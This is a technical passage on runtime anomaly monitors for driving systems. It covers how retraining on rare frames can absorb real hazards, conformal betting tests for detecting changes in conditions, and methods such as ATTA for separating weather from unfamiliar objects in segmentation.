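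1. Describe each whole image with a single list of numbers, its embedding. A small scratch barely changes the embedding, so a scratched screw still looks like a screw.
2. For each image, find the largest angle between its embedding and any other, and halve it. Among the images within this half-angle, keep the nearest 85% as neighbours.
3. Count the neighbours of each image in that group, and take the most common count as the estimated size of the image's class.
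4. Arrange the estimated class sizes in order and find the point where they jump. Images in classes up to that size count as rare.
5. Clean the patches as SoftPatch does, which discards many rare ones.
6. Add the patches from the rare classes back to the memory.

The tests on MVTec kept all the normal training images for six of the fifteen products and cut the other nine to four images each, or to one. Defective images made up 10% of the training set. These are the AUROC figures:

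| Detector | Rare products (4 images) | Common products | Rare products (1 image) | Common products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 92.2% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 70.5% |
| SoftPatch | 67.7% | 97.5% | 60.7% | 97.5% |
| TailedCore | 95.8% | 95.3% | 93.5% | 95.8% |

VisA was harder. With one image per rare product, TailedCore reached 83.0% on rare products and 94.1% on common ones. AnomalyCLIP, a detector that relies on a pretrained image-and-text model, did about as well on rare products (83.3%) but much worse on common ones (80.3%).

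Across both collections, the search for small classes missed only 0.12% of the images in those classes but let in about 5% of the defective images. Because of these defective images, adding the rare classes back lowered the AUROC on common products from 97.9% to 95.3% in the one-image setting on MVTec.

TailedCore depends on defects being local and product types being visible in the whole image. A driving monitor could use the same distinction to separate an unusual bend from a box lying on an ordinary road. But fog changes the whole image, so a few foggy frames would look like a small class. TailedCore assumes that images in small classes are normal, so its last step would add the foggy frames back as rare normal inputs. The tests could not reveal this problem because all the contamination was in the common products. Safarov and colleagues, several of whom also worked on TailedCore, list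 it among methods that make strong assumptions about the training data.

*Disentangling Hardness from Noise*, a 2026 paper on classifying satellite images, estimates two kinds of uncertainty, one that shrinks as the model sees more examples and one that comes from ambiguity in the data. It gives more weight to examples with the first kind and softens the labels of examples with the second. This makes sense when the contamination consists of ambiguous or wrong labels. It would help a driving monitor less, because fog and a rare bend are both unfamiliar, and more examples would make either easier to reconstruct.

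### When the car gets through a hazard

Sorting alarms by the main system's behaviour makes the monitor depend on the system it is supposed to check independently. If the car gets through a hazard by luck, or the steering network is confident without good reason, the hazard enters the retraining data. Retraining then lowers the scores of similar hazards, so the monitor is less likely to flag them.

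A car may often stay on the road by luck during a real anomaly. On the Lake track, the steering network was more confident on straight roads than in bends taken at speed. Suppose the car enters fog on a straight stretch. The monitor raises alarms, the car stays in the centre of the road, and the rule labels the foggy frames as likely false alarms. After retraining, the monitor gives fog a low score. The car may then leave the road at the next foggy bend without a warning, although the original alarms were justified.

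Stocco and Tonella call this risk an open problem that may have far-reaching consequences. They report that it did not occur in their experiments, because the monitor detected most failures both before and after retraining. But it could hardly have occurred in the 2021 experiments. The retraining frames came from sunny drives, and rain appeared only in the tests, so no rainy frame could enter the retraining data as a false alarm. The results in rain show that retraining on sunny frames did not ruin the monitor. A direct test would be to retrain the monitor on frames from light rain that the car got through, then check whether it still raised alarms in heavier rain.

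Repeated success is much better evidence than a single success. If a car passes a bend safely 20 times, and the passes are independent, a failure rate above about 14% is unlikely (at 95% confidence). One safe drive through fog rules out only failure rates above 95%. A builder could therefore require several safe passes under varied conditions before treating an alarm as false. The builder could also require low uncertainty and a small distance from the ideal path. Either rule would leave some harmless rare frames out of the retraining data.

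### Five anomalies among a hundred frames

Suppose a drive gives 2,600 ordinary frames and 100 high-error frames that the sorting rule has labelled as likely false alarms. Of the 100, 95 are rare normal frames and 5 are anomalies. With equal weights, the anomalies' share of the total weight is

$$\frac{5}{2600+100} \approx 0.19\%$$

If each high-error frame counts ten times, the share becomes

$$\frac{5 \times 10}{2600 + 100 \times 10} = \frac{50}{3600} \approx 1.39\%$$

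The rare normal frames' share has risen 7.5-fold, from 3.5% to 26.4%, and so has the anomalies' share, because both groups get the same weight. Weights based on each frame's own error can raise the anomalies' share further. If the anomalies' errors were three times those of the rare frames, each anomaly would count thirty times, and their share would be 150/3,700, or about 4.1%.

*CARE* (2026) describes a similar problem in classifiers. Wrong labels are typically more common in rare classes, so rebalancing towards those classes also amplifies the wrong labels. In the driving example, anomalies make up 0.19% of all frames but 5% of the frames that get extra weight.

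A share of 1.39% sounds harmless, but the two-axis example shows that it can be enough to change what the autoencoder learns. Let the 2,600 ordinary frames and the 95 rare ones have the same variances as before, and add a third axis on which normal frames are all at zero and the five anomalies are at 15. The anomalies are at zero on the other two axes. An autoencoder with one latent dimension and no offset keeps the axis with the largest weighted mean square:

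| Axis | Equal weights | High-error frames weighted tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mainly ordinary frames) | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 2 (mainly rare normal frames) | 0.41 | 2.45 |
| 3 (only anomalies) | 0.42 | 3.13 |

With equal weights, the autoencoder keeps axis 1, and each anomaly has an error of 225. After reweighting, it keeps axis 3, so the anomalies' error falls to zero and the monitor accepts them, while the rare normal frames still have an error of about 9. If the builder had removed the five anomalies before reweighting, the same tenfold weight would have made the autoencoder keep axis 2, as intended.

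### Limiting the damage before retraining

Capping the weight at 5 in this example would reduce the anomalies' share from 1.39% to 0.81%. It would also reduce the rare frames' share from 26.4% to 15.3%, but the autoencoder would still keep axis 3. A cap is most useful when weights depend on the error, because it stops an extreme anomaly from counting more than a rare normal frame.

A builder could also drop the frames with the highest errors and give extra weight to the rest. *DORO* (2021) found that training methods that concentrate on badly fitted examples are sensitive to outliers, and it applies this idea to them. In an experiment in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), replacing 5% of the data with outliers made a related method perform worse than ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line. As a remedy, that paper also filters out the worst-fitted examples.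 *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that DORO's mathematical guarantees are limited. Monitors face a more basic problem. A sharp sunny bend may have a higher error than a straight road in light fog, in which case dropping the highest errors would remove the bend and keep the fog.

The builder can check more directly by keeping recordings of known anomalies, such as heavy rain and obstacles, out of all training and scoring them before and after each update. If their scores fall towards the threshold, the new weights have probably made the monitor less sensitive, and the builder should reject the update or examine the added frames. The builder can also include these recordings in the wider regression tests that follow an update. They can reveal a loss of sensitivity only to the kinds of hazard they contain.

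The builder can also choose the weights using held-back data. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* argues that a small, clean validation set is necessary when training data may be both imbalanced and mislabelled, and it chooses the weights that minimise the loss on that set. For a monitor, the set would need both rare and common normal frames, or the weights would neglect the rare ones. *Interactive Reweighting for Mitigating Label Quality Issues* (2023) warns that automatically selected validation examples work less well if they contain errors or don't cover the full variety of the data, so it has experts correct and extend the set.

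People can also inspect the frames chosen for extra weight. At 13 frames a second, 100 frames are less than eight seconds of video, so one person could check them all. With a fleet of cars, a person might check only a sample. A random 20 of the 100 frames would include at least one of the five anomalies 68% of the time, and a random 45 would do so 95% of the time. A reviewer who finds one anomaly should check the whole batch, especially the neighbouring frames, which probably show the same event.

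Ranking the frames before review can save time. Safarov and colleagues sorted training images by their method's scores and found that a reviewer working from the top would find every defect after inspecting far fewer images than with the original detector's ranking. In a driving monitor, rare normal frames would also rank near the top, so the reviewer could approve them for extra weight while removing the anomalies.

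## Detecting a change in conditions from a stream of inputs

A frame from a rare bend in sunny weather and the first frame of a rainstorm can have the same anomaly score, so no threshold on single frames can separate them, but the scores of the frames that follow can. The bend might give one second of high scores on each lap, about as often next month as now, while rain raises the scores for as long as it lasts.

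The simplest way to use this difference is to count the alarms in each run and compare the count with the usual one. However, the count is complete only when the run ends, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with repeated checks. If each check independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 runs is 63%. Statisticians have developed tests that give a valid answer after every frame, with a false-alarm guarantee that covers the whole stream.

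### Turning anomaly scores into p-values

These tests start by ranking each new score against scores from normal conditions. The builder sets aside a calibration set of $n$ nominal frames that the monitor did not train on, and records their scores $v_1, \dots, v_n$. A new frame with score $v_{n+1}$ then gets the conformal p-value

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : v_i > v_{n+1}\} + u\,\#\{i : v_i = v_{n+1}\}}{n+1}$$

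The counts cover all $n+1$ scores, including the new one, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A small p-value means the new score is unusually high. If 19 of 999 calibration frames score higher than the new frame and none ties with it, $p$ lies between 0.019 and 0.020.

If conditions have not changed, the new frame is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This is true of any anomaly score, even a poor one, because the p-value depends only on the ranking. It requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the frames is equally probable. *Betting on Moments* (2026) presents exchangeability as the formal version of the idea that the future looks like the past.

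Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) point out in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that a small p-value can have several causes. The input may be a rare one from the same distribution, it may come from a different distribution, or the examples may not have been drawn independently. A monitor that raised an alarm at every p-value below 0.05 would flag one normal frame in twenty, just as a 95th-percentile threshold does, so detecting a shift requires combining evidence from many p-values.

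### Betting on small p-values

Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets, before each frame, that its p-value will be small. In one simple version of the bet, each frame multiplies the capital by $1.5 - p$. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48, a p-value of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.9 cuts it to 60% of what it was. When all p-values are equally likely, the multiplier averages exactly 1:

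$$\int_0^1 (1.5 - p)\,dp = 1$$

The game is therefore fair as long as conditions stay normal. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. The gambler's capital is called a test martingale because its growth is evidence against normal conditions.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, states how strong that evidence is. If $M_t$ is the capital after $t$ frames and no shift has occurred, then

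$$P(M_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching $c$. Because the game is fair, the expected capital on quitting cannot exceed the starting capital of 1. That expected capital is at least $c$ times the chance of ever reaching $c$, so the chance is at most $1/c$. With a threshold of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the stream runs.

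In steady rain that gives every frame a p-value of 0.02, the capital is about 75 after 11 frames and 110 after 12. At 13 frames a second, the alarm comes in less than a second. An isolated rare frame with the same p-value multiplies the capital by 1.48 only once. In normal driving, the capital typically shrinks by about 4.4% a frame, because the average logarithm of $1.5 - p$ is $-0.045$, so about nine ordinary frames cancel the gain. The game is still fair because large gains in a few runs offset the slow losses in most.

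This bet also limits the effect of a single frame, because the multiplier never exceeds 1.5. The capital takes 12 frames in a row to reach 100, even if each is stranger than anything in the calibration set. Cai and Koutsoukos instead use the power martingale, whose multiplier is $\epsilon p^{\epsilon-1}$ for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the capital by 3.54, so four rainy frames are enough for an alarm, but a single frame with a p-value of 0.0001 multiplies it by 50. The slower bet looks like the better choice for telling rain from a rare frame, because it responds more to how long the high scores last than to how extreme they are.

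### Recovering from a long normal stretch

The steady losses in normal driving also delay the detection of a later change. After a three-minute sunny run of 2,340 frames, the capital has typically shrunk to about $10^{-46}$. If the same rain began then, the capital would take 282 rainy frames, or 22 seconds, to reach 100.

One remedy is not to bet some of the capital. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a strategy called the composite jumper, which divides the capital between betting on small p-values, betting on large ones and not betting, and moves it between these three options at several speeds. The total capital then never falls below 0.2.

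The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure works as if a new gambler with a capital of 1 joined at every frame. It raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined capital reaches $c$. If rainy frames again have a p-value of 0.02, the combined capital passes 20,000 within 23 frames, no matter how long the sunshine lasted. However, the procedure has a weaker guarantee, which is only that the average time until a false alarm is at least $c$ frames, or about 26 minutes of driving when $c$ is 20,000. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes another restarting version that is more sensitive to late changes than a single running bet and keeps the stronger guarantee.

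### Why consecutive video frames break the guarantee

The guarantee requires each p-value to be an independent draw, but neighbouring video frames show almost the same scene. A rare bend that lasts one second gives 13 frames, each with a p-value of about 0.02. Starting from 1, the capital rises to $1.48^{13} \approx 163$, so the test raises an alarm at a bend that the car takes safely on every lap. If the frames were independent, the chance that 13 particular p-values would all be 0.02 or less would be about $8 \times 10^{-23}$, but on the track this happens once a lap because the frames are so similar.

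Raising the threshold helps surprisingly little:

| Threshold | Promised chance of a false alarm | Consecutive frames at $p = 0.02$ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 36 |

A bend of 47 frames, or 2% of a typical run, would pass all three thresholds. It would also set off the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with a threshold of 20,000, but a one-second bend would not.

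A better remedy is to score events instead of frames. The builder could divide each run into five-second stretches and compare the highest anomaly score in each with the highest scores in stretches from earlier sunny runs. The rare bend would then affect one or two of the 36 stretches in a run and multiply the capital by at most 2.25. Rain would affect every stretch, but the alarm would sound only after 12 stretches, or one minute.

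Thinning the stream has a similar effect. If the test uses one frame every four seconds, even the 47-frame bend contributes only one p-value, and rain sets off the alarm within 48 seconds. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026), which is about finding when a change happened, supports thinning under a strict condition. Exact guarantees are possible if observations more than some fixed number of steps apart are independent. Otherwise, the guarantees are generally only approximate.

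Real driving probably doesn't meet the condition. Clouds can dim a road for ten minutes, and frames taken four seconds apart then will have similar scores. Calibration data with many cloudy and clear spells would make each cloudy frame look less unusual, but a long spell would still produce a run of similar p-values. The builder therefore has to check the false-alarm rate on long normal recordings rather than rely on the $1/c$ formula alone.

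*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a test designed for whole episodes, such as one run of an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network classifies data as new or old. The test bets that each answer will be right, because without a shift the network can do no better than chance. Each correct answer multiplies the test's capital by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so 13 correct answers in a row take it past 100.

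In a flight simulator, the test raised an alarm after an average of 14.9 iterations when Hindy and colleagues added noise to the camera images, and after 21.7 when the aircraft moved to a new airport. A standard conformal martingale took 38.1 and 62.8 iterations, respectively. Neither method raised a false alarm in trials without a shift. But if each iteration is a complete taxi run, even 15 could take days to collect.

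Hindy and colleagues ran one test on the system's inputs and another on its outputs. A worn camera should change the images but not the aircraft's deviations from the centreline, while a new airport should change both. Distinguishing the two causes this way assumes that degraded images do not affect the outputs. DAVE-2's failures in rain show that they can, in which case bad weather would produce the same test results as a new airport.

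### The emergency-braking study

*Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) tested a betting monitor on a simulated car that brakes for obstacles. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from camera images, and another controls the brakes. The simulator's rain setting was between 0 and 20 for the 15,920 training images and the 3,980 calibration images. The test had 50 runs in the same light rain and 50 in heavier rain, with the setting between 30 and 100.

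The monitor is a variational autoencoder that also estimates the distance. It processes each frame as follows:

1. Draw $N$ random codes for the frame and rebuild the image from each, which gives $N$ reconstruction errors and $N$ p-values.
2. Bet on the $N$ p-values in turn with the power martingale, starting from a capital of 1, and average the final capital over all values of $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. Call this average $M_t$ for frame $t$.
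3. Add $\log M_t - \delta$ to a running total that cannot fall below zero, and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. This is a CUSUM, or cumulative sum, detector.

The values of $N$ were 5, 10 and 20. They are numbers of reconstructions per frame, not window lengths in frames, and the running total is what carries evidence from one frame to the next. (The 2020 study did include a version with a sliding window of frames.)

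Cai and colleagues also tried weighting each pixel's error by its influence on the distance estimate, so that the monitor would ignore badly rebuilt details that do not affect braking.

| Reconstructions per frame | False alarms, unweighted | False alarms, weighted | Heavy-rain runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 10 | 0 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 20 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

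The weighting did help with another kind of shift. When the training data left out distances between 15 and 45 metres, the weighting reduced missed runs from 11–14 out of 50 to 2 or 3.

The weighted monitor's false alarms probably have the same cause as the false alarm at the bend. Cai and colleagues noticed that this monitor's p-values fell towards the end of a normal run because the car ahead filled more of the image, so more pixels counted. Those frames are normal but consecutive.

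Drawing ten reconstructions does not solve this problem, because all ten come from the same frame. If a rare normal frame has a p-value of 0.02, its reconstructions will have p-values close to 0.02. With $N = 10$, $\delta = 4$, a threshold of 40 and natural logarithms, each such frame adds about 9.9 to the running total, and five of them set off the alarm. The braking system takes a frame every 50 milliseconds, so a quarter of a second of an unusual but harmless scene would trigger it.

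The lack of false alarms without the weighting is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The normal test runs used the same range of settings as the training runs, and the study did not add rare normal scenes. It also left out values between 20 and 30 on the rain scale, where a monitor would have the most difficulty deciding. It counted every run above that range as a shift, even if the car could still brake in time.

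### How WATCH absorbs a mild shift

An ordinary test martingale responds to any change that affects its scores, including harmless ones. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to raise no alarm when a model still works under the new conditions. WATCH runs two tests side by side.

The first test uses only the inputs. It scores each input by its distance from the nearest earlier ones and bets on the resulting p-values. The second, main test scores the model's errors, for example the gap between a predicted number and the correct one. It runs as an ordinary conformal test until the first test's capital passes a set level, then starts reweighting the calibration data to resemble the new inputs.

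To find the weights, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The classifier's answers give an estimate of the density ratio $w(x) = g(x)/f(x)$, where $f$ is the old distribution of inputs and $g$ the new one. After scaling the weights to sum to 1, the p-value becomes

$$p = \sum_{i} \tilde w_i\left[\mathbf{1}\{v_i > v_{\text{new}}\} + u\,\mathbf{1}\{v_i = v_{\text{new}}\}\right]$$

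This reweighting changes what the test compares a new observation with, and leaves the model itself alone.

Suppose the calibration set for a driving network contains 900 dry frames and 100 frames in drizzle, and the steering errors are larger in drizzle. A new drizzle frame has a typical error for drizzle, so 50 of the drizzle frames and none of the dry ones have a larger error. Its ordinary p-value is about 0.05. If drizzle now makes up 90% of the stream, each drizzle frame gets a weight of $0.9/0.1 = 9$ and each dry frame a weight of $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$. The weighted p-value is then about

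$$\frac{50 \times 9}{100 \times 9 + 900 \times 0.11} \approx 0.45$$

The capital stops growing, because the error is ordinary for the weather.

In a downpour the calibration set may contain nothing comparable, and no choice of weights can supply it. The new observation then takes up much of the total weight itself. When its share reaches a set limit, WATCH deliberately uses a smaller p-value, which brings the alarm closer. The two tests together suggest a cause:

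| Input test | Main test | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | Silent | Covariate shift that reweighting can absorb |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe to absorb |
| Silent | Alarm | Concept shift, a change in the right answer for a given input |

### What the WATCH experiments found

The first experiment used survey data on medical spending. A neural network made 3,000 predictions in sequence, each a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After the 500th prediction, the people in the stream were younger and better educated. The ranges then contained the true value even more often, so the change was harmless. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted one narrowed the ranges and raised none.

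In the second experiment, Prinster and colleagues corrupted small photographs by changing their brightness. With the mildest corruption and more than half of the images clean, the ordinary test raised an alarm and the weighted test did not. With the most severe corruption and 30% clean images, the weighted test raised an alarm. At level 3 of 5, with 40% clean images, the weighted test's capital rose, but not enough to raise an alarm. An appendix to the paper treats level 3 as harmful, which would make this a missed alarm.

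The weighted test averaged 12.2 unnecessary alarms across all types of mild corruption, compared with 34.3 for the ordinary test. The weighted test missed slightly more changes at the mildest level (6.6 versus 5.9) but fewer at the most severe (0.9 versus 1.2).

Prinster and colleagues also altered the correct answers in three datasets to create concept shifts. They counted how many observations WATCH needed to detect the shifts, and compared this with a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks how often the predicted ranges miss the correct answer. They set both methods to a 1% chance of a false alarm.

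| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Tracking misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 114.8 | 536.6 |
| Bike sharing | 190.0 | 192.4 | 602.5 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 169.7 | 802.9 |

The martingales were three to five times as fast. The ordinary one did as well as the weighted one, so the speed comes from betting on the size of the errors, not from the reweighting. The advantage shrinks under the weaker kind of guarantee, which the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure gives. With that procedure, the weighted test took 102.1 observations on medical spending and 155.6 on bike sharing, compared with 111.3 and 154.3 for the corresponding method by Podkopaev and Ramdas.

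### Labels and a corrected theorem

WATCH's main test needs the correct answer for each observation. A hospital may learn it days later, but a car on the road never receives the correct steering angle. If the car can measure its position, cross-track error could be used instead of the steering angle. The monitor's anomaly score is a poorer substitute because it depends only on the image. A reweighted test based on that score would show whether the calibration data cover the new images, but not whether the car still steers well. Without labels or a substitute, only the input test is left, and it reacts to harmless light rain as well as to a dangerous downpour.

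Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theorem behind their guarantee. The first four versions of the paper stated that weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are right. The fifth version, prepared with help from the AI model Claude Opus 5, adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which means that the next observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order.

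A three-step example in the paper shows why the condition is necessary. The first two observations are coin flips, 0 or 1. If they differ, the third always equals the second; if they match, the third is another coin flip. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but the third p-value depends on the second. A gambler who bets $1.5 - p$ on the third observation only when the second p-value is below 0.5 makes an average profit of 8.3% on that bet, although nothing has shifted. The game is therefore not fair, and Ville's inequality does not apply.

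The correction does not affect the experiments, because WATCH tests a hypothesis that assumes independent observations, and these always meet the condition. Video does not meet it, because the order of recent frames shows which way the car is moving along the track and therefore which frames will come next.

The guarantee also has a smaller gap. Once WATCH starts reweighting, it stops adding new observations to the calibration set, so all later p-values depend on the same calibration data. If those data happen to contain unusually small errors, every later p-value is slightly too small. The exact guarantee needs fresh calibration data for each observation, or a set so large that chance variation no longer matters. A driving monitor with a fixed set of sunny frames has the same weakness. Adding each new frame to the set would avoid it, but after enough rain the set would contain so many rainy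 frames that rain would no longer look unusual.

### Shifts too slight to see in one image

A betting test can accumulate only the evidence that the scores contain. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence single images give when a covariate shift is slight. Their normal data came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and one of their shifted sets was ImageNet-V2, which other researchers later collected by the same procedure.

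Fourteen detectors that used no labelled examples of the shift had AUROCs between about 54% and 59% on ImageNet-V2, where 50% is chance. Most of the anomaly detectors did worse, and PatchCore scored 50.03%. A detector trained with labelled examples of shifted images reached 90.6%. Larger shifts were easier to detect, and the best methods without labelled examples reached about 87% on paintings and sketches of the same objects.

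These figures are for single images, and detection can improve when evidence is combined across a stream. An AUROC of 55% means that p-values average 0.45 after the shift instead of 0.5. If their density declines linearly as p increases and the observations are independent, the $1.5 - p$ bet takes about 600 observations to reach 100. A more cautious bet, $1 + 0.6(0.5 - p)$, takes about 300, or 20 minutes of driving at one frame every four seconds. At an AUROC of 52.5%, even the best bet takes about four times as long, and at 50% this test cannot detect the shift. Over such long periods, ordinary changes in cloud and traffic could easily change the p-values by the same amount.

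Gabetni and colleagues' own method needs a pool of images from the new conditions, but these don't need labels. It labels the images in the pool furthest from the normal data as shifted and the nearest as normal, spreads these labels step by step to neighbouring images, and trains a classifier on the result. On slight shifts from ImageNet it averaged 97.9%, and on a driving dataset it separated normal from adverse conditions with an AUROC of 82.8%. A fleet operator could run it on a day's images, but the images furthest from the normal data may include rare sunny bends. On a day without any shift, the method could therefore learn to classify those bends as a change in conditions.

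A conformal test can miss even a drastic change. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a change that leaves the p-values uniform, so no bet on them can gain on average, even though the test's score uses full knowledge of the original distribution. An autoencoder could come close to this if fog made distant scenery smoother and easier to reconstruct but nearby objects harder, leaving the ranking of the scores much the same. A second test with a different kind of score might still detect the fog, as might methods that detect weather and unfamiliar objects separately within each image.

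## Separating weather from unfamiliar objects within one image

Rain changes almost every pixel of a camera image, while an animal on the road changes only a few. An anomaly score that averages over the whole image can't distinguish the two. Suppose a monitor's reconstruction error is normally 1 unit at every pixel. If an animal covers 1% of the image and raises the error there to 51, the average rises to 1.5. Light rain that raises the error to 1.5 at every pixel gives the same score.

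Scoring each pixel separately makes an unfamiliar object, such as an animal, easier to see. But weather also affects images unevenly, so a bank of fog or a reflection on wet tarmac can appear as a patch of high scores too.

Whether a monitor should ignore weather depends on what its alarm is for. If the alarm makes the car brake for obstacles, a monitor that reacts to wet tarmac is useless in rain. If the alarm warns that the steering is about to fail, rain is one of the main things the monitor has to detect, as DAVE-2's crashes showed. A monitor built for obstacles could fail to raise an alarm when the car slides off a wet bend.

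Much of the work on separating weather from unfamiliar objects comes from semantic segmentation, where a network assigns each pixel to a class such as road, car or person. A pixel gets a high anomaly score when it fits none of the known classes. Unlike SelfOracle's autoencoder, these networks learn from labelled pixels, and many also train on examples of unknown objects.

### How ATTA adapts to each image

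Gao, Yan and He (2023), in *ATTA*, showed that weather can badly distort pixel scores. They tested PEBAL, a detector of unknown objects trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs without rain, fog, snow or darkness. On Cityscapes images with objects pasted in, a threshold that caught 95% of the unknown pixels wrongly flagged 1.5% of the normal ones. When they added artificial fog, the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged rose to 92%.

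ATTA adjusts the network to each image and restores the original network before the next one. The first adjustment is to batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using means and spreads recorded during training. Fog changes the signals, so the recorded values no longer suit them. The procedure is:

1. In each normalisation layer $l$, calculate the mean $\mu_l(x)$ and spread $\sigma_l(x)$ of the signals for this image. Add up their Kullback–Leibler divergences from the recorded values, and convert the total $D$ into a probability that the whole image comes from changed conditions, $P = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big((D+a)/b\big)$. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the variation among training images.
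2. Mix the two sets of statistics in proportion to that probability. The new mean is $\hat\mu_l = P\,\mu_l(x) + (1-P)\,\mu_l^{\text{train}}$, and the variance follows the same rule.
3. Fit two bell curves to the image's pixel scores, one for known and one for unknown objects, and use them to estimate each pixel's probability of being unknown. Treat pixels below 0.3 as known and those above 0.6 as unknown, and ignore the rest.
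4. Update the network's final layers once, so that its predictions on the selected pixels become more certain. Likely unknown pixels have a class of their own, with extra weight because there are usually few of them.

If the recorded mean is 10 and a foggy image has a mean of 14, a probability of 0.9 gives a new mean of 13.6. A small animal barely changes an average taken over the whole image, so it has little effect on the first two steps. An animal close enough to fill the frame might have a larger effect.

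The separate class in step 4 keeps the network from becoming more certain that the animal belongs to a known class. Tent, an older method, increases certainty about the known classes everywhere in the image, so it also makes the network more certain that the animal is, say, road.

Step 3 fits a second bell curve even when the image shows an empty road with nothing unknown in it. That curve may fit the normal pixels that are hardest to classify, and step 4 would then train the network to treat those pixels as unknown.

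### Results with and without weather changes

The table gives the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unknown pixels. "Always renormalising" means using each image's own statistics, as if $P$ were always 1.

| Method | Pasted objects, artificial smog, colour changes and blur | Lost & Found, conditions like the training data | Road Anomaly, varied weather and places |
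|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL alone | 97.2% | 4.8% | 44.6% |
| Always renormalising | 4.3% | 29.4% | 59.4% |
| Tent | 4.4% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| ATTA | 2.9% | 4.5% | 33.6% |

Always renormalising removes nearly all the harm from the artificial changes, but it increases false alarms on Lost & Found sixfold. Estimating whether conditions have changed, and adjusting the renormalisation accordingly, avoids most of those extra false alarms.

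Gao and colleagues chose ATTA's settings on the artificially altered images, so the first column overstates its performance. Road Anomaly, a set of 60 internet photographs that includes snow, rain, fog, night scenes and village roads, is a fairer test. ATTA still wrongly flagged a third of the normal pixels in it. Most of the improvement came from the normalisation, which on its own reduced that share from 44.6% to 37.5%. ATTA's results also depend on the detector it starts from, and with a simpler score it made the result on Lost & Found slightly worse.

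The artificial changes damaged segmentation as well as the anomaly scores. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 87.5% to 58.8%, and ATTA restored it to 85.6%. PEBAL's high scores on the altered images were therefore partly warranted, because the network was misclassifying much of the scene. Lowering the scores is justified with ATTA because it also repairs the network. A separate monitor that learned to ignore fog would remove the warning without correcting the main system's errors.

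ATTA's adaptation increased the processing time for a large image from 1.2 to 2.7 seconds on an older graphics card. When Gao and colleagues let the updates accumulate from one image to the next, the false-alarm rate on Road Anomaly rose to 51% or 68%, depending on the order of the images. Those photographs are unrelated, so consecutive frames from one car might give better results.

### Training on generated weather and objects

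Later work dealt with the problem during training, so that the network needs no adjustment on the road. *Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) first showed that preparing a network for one kind of change can make it worse at handling the other. The test images showed streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness, with unknown objects added. At the threshold that caught 95% of unknown pixels, an ordinary network wrongly flagged 55.5% of normal ones. Training with blurred and recoloured images, a common way to prepare for new conditions, raised this to 72.8%.

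Their remedy is to train on images that contain both kinds of change:

1. Take the map of labelled regions for a Cityscapes photograph and paste in the outline of an unknown object.
2. Have an image generator draw a new scene from the map, with a text prompt that names the object, one of 100 cities, the weather, and day or night.
3. Discard images where the object is missing, badly shaped or too much like a known class.
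4. Train the anomaly score on the originals and the generated images, then fine-tune the rest of the network.

Write $u_i$ for the score of a known pixel in an original photograph, $u_c$ for a known pixel in a generated one, and $u_o$ for a pixel of an unknown object. With the first of the two network designs they tested, the training aims at

$$u_o - u_i \ge 10, \qquad u_o - u_c \ge 5, \qquad u_c - u_i \le 5$$

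A car in generated snow may therefore score a little higher than the same car in the original photograph, but an unknown object must score higher than both. (The printed formula for the last condition would push $u_c$ below $u_i$, which contradicts the paper's description and looks like a sign error.)

The next table uses the same measure. RPL is another detector trained on examples of unknown objects, and MUAD is a set of computer-generated scenes in which familiar objects also look different.

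| Method | Road Anomaly | Adverse weather with added objects | MUAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 44.6% | 14.4% | 47.6% |
| PEBAL with ATTA | 33.6% | not tested | not tested |
| RPL | 17.7% | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Generated images, DeepLabv3+ network | 16.1% | 1.0% | 18.7% |
| Generated images, Mask2Former network | 7.5% | 0.5% | 24.7% |

Later methods have clearly beaten ATTA's result, but generated images explain only part of the difference. RPL had already cut the false-alarm rate on Road Anomaly to 17.7% without them. When Gao and colleagues trained RPL on the generated images using its original training method, the rate rose to 21.9%, so their new training method matters as much as the new images.

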